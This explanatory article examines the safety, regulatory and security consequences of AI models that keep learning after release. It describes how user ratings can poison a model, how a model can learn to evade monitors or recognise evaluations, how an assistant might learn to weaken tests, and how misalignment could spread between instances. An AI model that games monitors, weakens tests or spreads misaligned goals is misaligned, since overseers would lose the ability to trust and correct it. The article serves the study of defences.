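The EU AI Act also allows for changes planned in advance, but gives less detail. The relevant provisions cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and would not normally apply to a general coding assistant.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the systems' future inputs. For example, if a company interviews only the applicants its software recommends, it collects no data on how well the others would have done. Retraining may then reinforce the software's original mistakes.

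Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, which checks whether a system complies with the Act, after any "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider planned it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 without changing either paragraph, but it postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 15(4) will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and education. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The postponement doesn't cover the section containing Article 43, so Article 43(4) has formally applied since 2 August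 2026, but it will have little practical effect until the requirements checked in the assessment also apply.

The EU system often involves less outside review than the American one. For most categories of stand-alone high-risk system, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, so it can decide which future changes to allow and approve its own plan. Authorities may inspect the documentation later.

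Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that many approaches to AI regulation treat a model as a finished product, and expects pressure for rules on how developers let their models change. In one example, an insurance agent's ordinary use of a tool gradually teaches it to discriminate illegally. The agent caused the change without intending it, but the developer understands the technology better, and a third company may have adapted the model for insurers. A limit on learning agreed in advance could help settle who is liable if one of them allowed the model to exceed it, but would help less if the discrimination developed entirely within the limit.

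### Testing a sequence of versions

Both regulatory systems need a way to tell whether a series of permitted changes is going wrong. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, with an automatic re-evaluation if it drifts further. It also proposes detailed logs of what the model learned and continuous monitoring by regulators. None of these proposals is fully developed.

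For the coding assistant, the developer could require a full examination when any of the following happens:

- The refusal rate falls one percentage point below that of the last fully examined checkpoint.
- The KL divergence from that checkpoint exceeds an agreed limit.
- A new kind of production data enters training.
- The model has gone through 100 updates since the last examination, which takes about three weeks.

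The numbers are only illustrative. The limit on the number of updates is useful because it applies even if every measurement looks normal. A log would then help the developer find the cause of any problem. If a fault appears in one of 100 saved checkpoints and persists in all later ones, repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range will find the first faulty checkpoint in at most seven tests.

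These triggers respond to changes that have already happened. Pacchiardi and colleagues also want evaluators to predict how a learning system will change. They propose sandboxes, controlled environments in which many copies of a system learn from different sequences of interactions. Some sequences would come from testers, others from simulated users or the system's own choices. Evaluators would pause learning at regular intervals to measure each copy's abilities and tendencies. They could then use the results to train a monitor that makes these predictions for a deployed system, and stop or reverse the system's learning if the forecast looks dangerous or becomes unreliable.

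This could reveal problems that appear only after many updates, but it needs a realistic simulation of users, and simulated users tend to be too cooperative, as described in the first section. It also needs many simulated histories. Even if 100 independent histories all end well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, since at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures (0.97¹⁰⁰).

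Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two deeper difficulties. The first is that tiny differences may grow. If each update multiplied the difference between two copies by 1.1, a difference of 0.1% would reach about 12% after 50 updates, so a forecast would require impossibly precise measurements. With a factor of 0.9, the difference would almost disappear. They therefore recommend using learning rules that shrink differences, a requirement similar to the condition for stable retraining in the section on drift.

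The other difficulty is that a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour. Every history in the sandbox might settle into a harmless pattern, while an unusual sequence of requests leads a deployed copy into a dangerous one. Tests can therefore prove that a dangerous pattern exists by finding a single example, but they can't rule one out, however many harmless examples they produce. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that these problems may be unavoidable for general-purpose systems. They argue that developers can find out whether they are only by running such experiments on current systems, and should prefer designs that turn out to be predictable.

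### Failures nobody thought to measure

A measurable limit can miss a failure that nobody thought to measure. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have passed any limit based on OpenAI's offline tests, since none of them measured sycophancy. Mathematical proof has the same weakness, because a certified region protects only the property that the developer chose to certify. A regulator's approval has it too if the approved plan sets pass marks for the wrong properties.

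One reply is that general measures of change don't require anyone to name the failure beforehand. If flattery had spread through most of GPT-4o's responses, the KL divergence from the previous version might have risen enough to prompt a closer look, though it wouldn't have shown what to look for. A useful improvement can also cause an equally large rise, and a fault that affects few conversations may cause almost none.

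The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests also monitoring the mechanisms inside the model. If researchers knew which internal features produce refusals, they could check after each update whether those features still worked. This might give an earlier warning than behavioural tests, because a mechanism could weaken before the model began to answer harmful requests. But researchers don't yet have mature methods for following such features through training. Ponkshe and colleagues did not find separate safety directions in the weights, which suggests that the relevant mechanisms may be hard to isolate. A monitor for refusals would also miss sycophancy, which would need its own monitor.

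For now, it is more practical to have experts run open-ended tests at fixed intervals and to give them the authority to stop further updates. They would still miss some failures, and a fault could last for weeks between tests. The developer could shorten that period by testing more often, or allow fewer updates between tests so that the model can change less before the next one.

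## How continuous updating changes the threat model

A threat model describes what a developer is protecting, who might attack it, and what those attackers can do. The table compares a frozen coding assistant, which never trains on production data, with one version that trains on it every quarter and another that trains on it every five hours.

| | Frozen | Every quarter | Every five hours |
|---|---|---|---|
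| What needs protection | Weights, logs and each user's session | Also the training data and the next version | Also the live reward calculation, the automatic release gate and stored checkpoints |
| Who can influence the weights | Staff, intruders, and suppliers of data or software | Also any user whose data may enter training | The same people |
| What an ordinary user controls | Prompts and project files | Also ratings and kept edits, which staff have time to review | The same, but only software can check them in time |
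| How soon a user's attack takes effect | At once, but only in that session | After weeks or months | Within about ten hours |
| What the attacker can observe | Replies to prompts | Also one new version a quarter | Also four or five new versions a day |
| How long the effect lasts | Until the session ends | Usually at least a quarter | Until later training or a rollback removes it, and the attacker can renew it |

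The biggest change in who can attack a model comes when it starts training on user data, even if only quarterly, rather than when updates become continuous. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, lists "query access" and "training data control" as separate capabilities. In a product that learns from its users, anyone with a free account has query access and some control over the training data.

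Moving from quarterly updates to updates every five hours lets attackers work faster and leaves the staff who might have stopped them no time to act, though it adds no new contributors. Faster updates also help the developer, who can train away a known fault within hours.

### Trying again within a day

Suppose an attacker needs 20 attempts to find a method that works, and has to see the result of each before trying the next. This would take five years against the assistant updated quarterly and just over four days against the one updated every five hours.

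To tell whether an answer has gone from 10% of replies to 20% after an attack, the attacker would have to ask each version of the model the same question about 200 times, according to the formula used earlier for A/B tests. Even then, the attacker can't be sure the attack caused the change, since thousands of other people contributed to the same update. A developer could make the effect harder to detect by holding ratings for a random length of time before training on them, but the data would be less on-policy.

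On-policy training also helps the attacker because users can upvote an answer only when the model gives it. Each update that makes the attacker's answer more likely therefore creates more chances to upvote it before the next update. In the simple model from the section on poisoning, the average increase in log-odds from each attempt is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the attacker's answer. Suppose *p* starts at 1%, and the attacker makes enough attempts before each update to raise the log-odds by 2*p*(1 − *p*).

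| Updates | Time | How often the model gives the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 1% |
| 26 | 5 days | 2% |
| 49 | 10 days | 10% |
| 56 | 12 days | 50% |

If the same attempts all went into a single update, the answer would reach only 3%, because the attacker would have made every attempt while the answer was still rare. The example assumes that no honest user downvotes the answer, which is most plausible for an obscure subject. A developer watching this attack would see almost no change for a week and then a sudden one.

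Real attackers have taken advantage of repeated updates. Vassilev and colleagues describe three incidents, involving Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In each case, they say, the attackers made poisoned samples after the system's release, counting on it to keep updating. The evidence is weaker for VirusTotal than for Gmail. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, reports that someone used a code-altering tool to submit many variants of one ransomware program, and that the service classified even variants that didn't run as the same ransomware. MITRE doesn't report whether this harmed any detector.

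Vassilev and colleagues also describe attacks on software that detects intrusions in industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors because a plant's sensor readings drift over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector classifies those signals as normal during the real attack.

An attacker may have to keep contributing to maintain an attack's effect. In federated learning, the method Gboard uses, most backdoors fade if the compromised devices stop taking part regularly. Quarterly updates give the attacker four chances a year to renew a backdoor, while updates every five hours give 1,752.

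### Why a safety evaluation expires

A safety evaluation describes the checkpoint that evaluators tested. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an evaluation of a model that keeps learning has a "half-life", because after enough updates the model is a different system from the one they tested.

Suppose a report on the coding assistant contains 20 findings, such as "refuses to write malware", and each update has a 0.1% chance of making any given finding false. A single finding has an even chance of still being true after 693 updates, or 144 days. But the chance that all 20 are still true falls to one half after 35 updates, or about a week. Thirty-five quarterly updates would take almost nine years, although each would probably change the model more. These rates are invented, and real changes may be sudden, as one was in the OpenClaw experiments.

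The initiative describes three ways an evaluation could become inaccurate without an attack. The assistant might learn to exploit software flaws from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It might refuse less often, because users who object to a refusal are usually legitimate and are happier when it complies. Or it might learn to recognise evaluations by their style and behave more cautiously in them than elsewhere.

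Weaker refusals seem the most likely of these. A reward based only on users' reactions favours compliance whether or not the user is honest, because someone who wants malware for a crime is also pleased to receive it, and the eventual victims never rate the conversation.

Ordinary users don't reward a model for recognising tests, but the release gate could do so by accident. A developer who discards checkpoints that fail and continues training from those that pass will tend to keep any change that improves behaviour only on the tests.

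Testing every checkpoint would keep the evaluation current, but the initiative warns that the model may then learn from the tests. A developer with one shared model can mostly avoid this by giving evaluators accounts whose data never enters training. This doesn't work for an assistant that learns during a conversation, because the test conversation changes the assistant.

Training methods have a similar problem. Many techniques for evaluating and aligning models, such as reinforcement learning from feedback after pre-training, assume a single static base model, according to the abstract of *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk given in 2025 and 2026.

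### How far away continual learning was

In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought there was still time to prepare for continual learning at scale. It wrote that this had not reached frontier models, the most capable general models, and was "pretty far" off by AI standards.

Some products were already learning continuously by then. Cursor had been retraining Tab on users' live reactions, and OpenAI had continuously trained GPT-5's router. In 2026, Cursor described its five-hour updates to Composer, and GitHub turned on Copilot's memory by default for individual subscribers.

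None of these is a leading general-purpose model whose weights change with each conversation, so they don't strictly contradict the article. But that does little to protect them from attack. Tab and Composer write code for professional programmers, so they are worthwhile targets whether or not they rank among the most capable models.

Composer also falls between the article's two categories. Each checkpoint passes tests before release and stays fixed while people use it, as in the traditional process. An outside evaluator could therefore examine the exact checkpoint users receive, but might have only five hours before Cursor replaced it.

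### Who makes the last change

Developers normally do their safety work just before they freeze a model, so later training can't undo it. The 2026 essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the "last-mover advantage" and argues that continual learning removes it, because users' data changes the model after the developer has finished.

Continuous updating weakens safeguards such as testing before release. An agent that has worked for months may have memories that affect its behaviour. Testers can invent a set of memories of the same size, but a realistic chain of events in which each memory led to the next is much harder to invent.

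Filtering pre-training data also becomes less useful. Developers can leave dangerous information, such as how to make a weapon, out of a model's training data. A frozen model can still take in a limited amount of it during a conversation, but a model that keeps learning could acquire it over many conversations. The essay points out that an attacker could supply the information one piece at a time, whereas a company that sells fine-tuning can check a customer's whole dataset at once.

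The remaining safeguards belong to a field called AI control, which tries to prevent harm even if a model is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In trusted monitoring, a weaker model that the developer trusts checks a stronger model's outputs. Training the stronger model on the monitor's scores teaches it to get past the monitor. In untrusted monitoring, the monitor is as capable as the model it checks, but the developer trusts neither. The two could coordinate through a shared memory that people can't read, but if only the monitored model has that memory, the monitor is at a disadvantage.

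The essay is more optimistic about resampling, in which the system rejects a suspicious output and asks the model for another. It suggests excluding rejected outputs from training, and says this would leave resampling unaffected. That seems too optimistic for a system that learns from rewards, because discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero, as Composer's broken tool calls showed.

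Suppose users like a certain kind of insecure edit and give it an average reward of 0.75, but edits rejected by the monitor are discarded and contribute no reward. If the model writes the edit in a way that the monitor catches 90% of the time, the average reward per attempt is 0.075. If the monitor catches it only 10% of the time, the average is 0.675. Training therefore favours the version that more often gets past the monitor, even though the model never trains on a rejected edit. The developer would need to penalise insecure edits through some other check, or keep testing the monitor against new checkpoints.

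The last-change argument applies less strongly to a loop with a release gate, because the developer can still act after users have influenced the model. The essay itself suggests a short session of character training, which strengthens the values the developer wants the model to have, before each daily redeployment. Doing this every five hours would take time from each cycle, and the model would also need testing afterwards. The developer can't step in this way when a system writes to its own memory in the middle of a task.

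### Three routes to different goals

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that learning after release could change a model's goals as well as its skills, and describes three ways this could happen.

First, the developer no longer chooses most of the training tasks. It can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour before release, but afterwards the model learns to do well at whatever job people give it. The essay compares this to employees who become less honest about their hours because their firm rewards billable time. A coding assistant on a team that cares only about passing tests might similarly learn to weaken the tests.

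The second route is value systematisation, a term from the researcher Richard Ngo for replacing many separate values with a few simpler, broader ones. A person might start with ordinary moral intuitions and end up a utilitarian, who cares mainly about maximising welfare. An AI agent might do something similar when its goals conflict, when it faces a situation its instructions don't cover, or when its view of the world changes. Developers may also encourage this kind of reflection. Anthropic, for example, says in its published principles for Claude that it hopes Claude will endorse its own values after careful thought. If the agent stores its conclusions, they affect later sessions.

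The third route is transmission between instances, the separate running copies of a model. Agents that share a memory could pass on goals as well as facts. Some chatbots have already done this indirectly, by persuading users to post prompts online that recreate a particular persona in other chats.

The evidence is stronger for the first route than for the second. In the OpenClaw experiments, an agent learned to obey strangers' instructions from simulated users' approval of ordinary tasks. The second route rests mostly on argument, and the essay acknowledges that several researchers disagree about whether agents will reflect on their goals at all. An agent could think hard about how to fix a bug without asking whether bugs are worth fixing. The essay replies that planning already involves asking whether a smaller goal is worth pursuing, so agents will have the habit of questioning goals and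 might extend it to larger ones. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how often such questioning would change an agent's goals, or in what direction.

### More for overseers to inspect

The same essay lists benefits that partly offset these risks. If an agent stores its memories as text, overseers can read what it has learned as well as watch what it does. An agent that remembers its past actions can explain them better, if it is honest. The developer can also correct bad behaviour soon after discovering it, though the essay warns that a good method for teaching new skills may not work as well for teaching values.

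A commenter on the essay adds that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than its outputs do, and may be harder to fake. That may hold at first, but if the developer deletes suspicious memories and rewards agents whose memories look harmless, training could teach agents to write such memories, just as it can teach a model to get past a monitor. Even without this pressure, readable memories can hide problems, as the poisoned skills in the SkillJack experiments showed.

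Another suggestion in the comments is to have both the agent and its overseer keep learning, so that the overseer can correct weaknesses the agent has begun to exploit. For the coding assistant, this might mean retraining the automatic grader as new reward hacks appear. The developer would still need to find the hacks, and a grader that changes every few hours would make checkpoints harder to compare.

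According to the essay, companies will probably avoid the most dangerous design, in which updates are both unlimited and unreadable, at least in products for the general public, and text memory may be enough for most office work. However, competition could change this if open models with unlimited updates became much more capable, and companies might use such systems internally first. Text memory also has a disadvantage, because an agent whose learned habits are all in a few files can copy them to another agent without stealing any weights.

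### Misalignment that spreads after release

The model itself can be a source of harmful training data, because it writes much of the code in the logs. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models spread partly this way, and a harmful habit could too if users failed to notice it.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes a more serious version, in which one instance adopts a misaligned goal during use and passes it to others. Instances could influence one another through shared code, memory files or the internet. An instance that gained enough access to company systems could also alter other instances' instructions or tamper with the servers that run them. None of these routes requires a change to the weights, but continuous updating could make the misalignment last longer by training the next checkpoint on data from the affected instances.

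Tests before release could easily miss the first case. If one session in a million leads to the bad goal, a test of 100,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of including none of them. At that rate, an assistant that handles a million sessions a day would produce about one case daily. Tests could miss the goal even without any deception by the model, because the goal would not exist until a rare situation produced it.

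How far a habit spreads depends on how many other instances each affected instance influences. If the average is 0.5, a single case leads to two in total, counting itself. If it is 0.9, the total is ten, and above 1 the habit can keep spreading. Redwood argues that ambitious long-term goals are especially likely to spread, because they give an instance a reason to recruit others, which a quirk like a fondness for goblins does not.

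Redwood's main real-world example is from xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. This shows that an odd trait can spread during use, but not that an AI system can spread a goal deliberately. Around May 2026, Redwood considered spread during use the most plausible near-term way for a model to start consistently working against its developer, but thought it quite unlikely with the models of the time, which were unreliable and poor at planning and stealth.

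Redwood then compared what developers had published about their models.

| Document | What Redwood found |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos risk report | Discusses the spread of misalignment during deployment |
| Meta, Muse Spark report | Assesses the overall risk of losing control, but doesn't mention spread |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 system card | Gives relevant evidence, for example on monitoring, but doesn't discuss spread |
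| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 system card | No substantive analysis of loss of control |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 model card | No substantive analysis of loss of control |

The comparison predates GPT-6 Astra and other models from the second half of 2026, so it doesn't establish what the newest reports cover.

Anthropic mainly argued that Mythos wasn't good enough at long-term planning and stealth to spread misalignment unnoticed. Redwood Research largely agreed, but expected this argument to stop holding soon as models improved. It also criticised Anthropic for leaving the analysis out of the report's overall risk assessment. Redwood recommends that the assessment consider whether a model's motives stay stable throughout its use, instead of assuming they won't change after release.

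### Where the security taxonomies are thin

Developers often start a threat model from a published list of attacks. The lists from NIST, MITRE and OWASP all include training data poisoning, but they contain much less about attackers who poison the data just by using a product.

Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks into those on training and those on a deployed model. They discuss the dangers of systems that keep learning in their section on predictive AI, such as spam filters. For generative AI, they classify data poisoning as a supply-chain attack and focus on data collected from the internet, though they note attackers could also target human feedback.

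They also say that poisoning is "difficult to mount in the real world" because the attacker needs control over the training process. This is reasonable for a frozen model, but much less so for one that trains on its users' ratings.

Their lists of attackers' capabilities have no exact match for someone who rates a model's answers. The list for predictive AI includes an attacker who can choose training examples but not their labels. A user of the coding assistant has nearly the opposite power, choosing the rating while the model writes the response. Defences designed against one of these attackers may therefore not work against the other.

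MITRE's July 2026 release includes manipulating "feedback and data-collection processes" in its definition of training data poisoning, but the entry lists only two routes for an attacker: access to the training pipeline and a compromised supplier. Attackers can also use an ordinary user account. In MITRE's own case study of Tay, users influenced the system by talking to it.

MITRE has a separate entry for memory, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, which covers instructions that an attacker adds to an agent's memory or to an earlier message in a conversation. This separation is useful because memories are easier to delete than weights are to correct. It fits less well when a system trains on conversations that its memories have influenced, because a single planted instruction can then affect both the memory and the weights.

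OWASP's *Development-time threats* is the most direct about learning from users. It warns that training data collected during operation can be poisoned, for example by fake accounts that post positive reviews so that a system recommends a product more often. One defence it lists is to outnumber a small set of poisoned examples with clean ones, but Souly and colleagues' results suggest that this may not work well against a backdoor.

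OWASP's ranking of risks for applications built on language models is a poor guide for a product that learns from its users. Poisoning was fourth in 2025, when OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defined it as manipulation of pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data (data converted into numbers for searching). It is fifth in the 2026 edition, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Practitioners put prompt injection first despite relatively few recorded incidents, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports, and most of the applications they protect probably don't retrain a model every few hours. OWASP's separate list for agents includes memory and context poisoning, according to AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions*.

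NIST's taxonomy also deliberately leaves out failures that have no attacker, such as ordinary drift. A developer who used it alone could prepare for false ratings but miss a gradual loss of refusals caused by honest users' ratings.

Updating a model every few hours also changes what some standard defences can show. OWASP recommends recording a checksum of the approved weights and comparing it before deployment and after each update. Any change to a frozen model's checksum is suspicious, but every legitimate update to the coding assistant changes its checksum, so the pipeline has to approve a new one every five hours. A match shows that users are getting the checkpoint that passed the release gate, but a checkpoint trained on poisoned ratings would also match if it had passed the gate.
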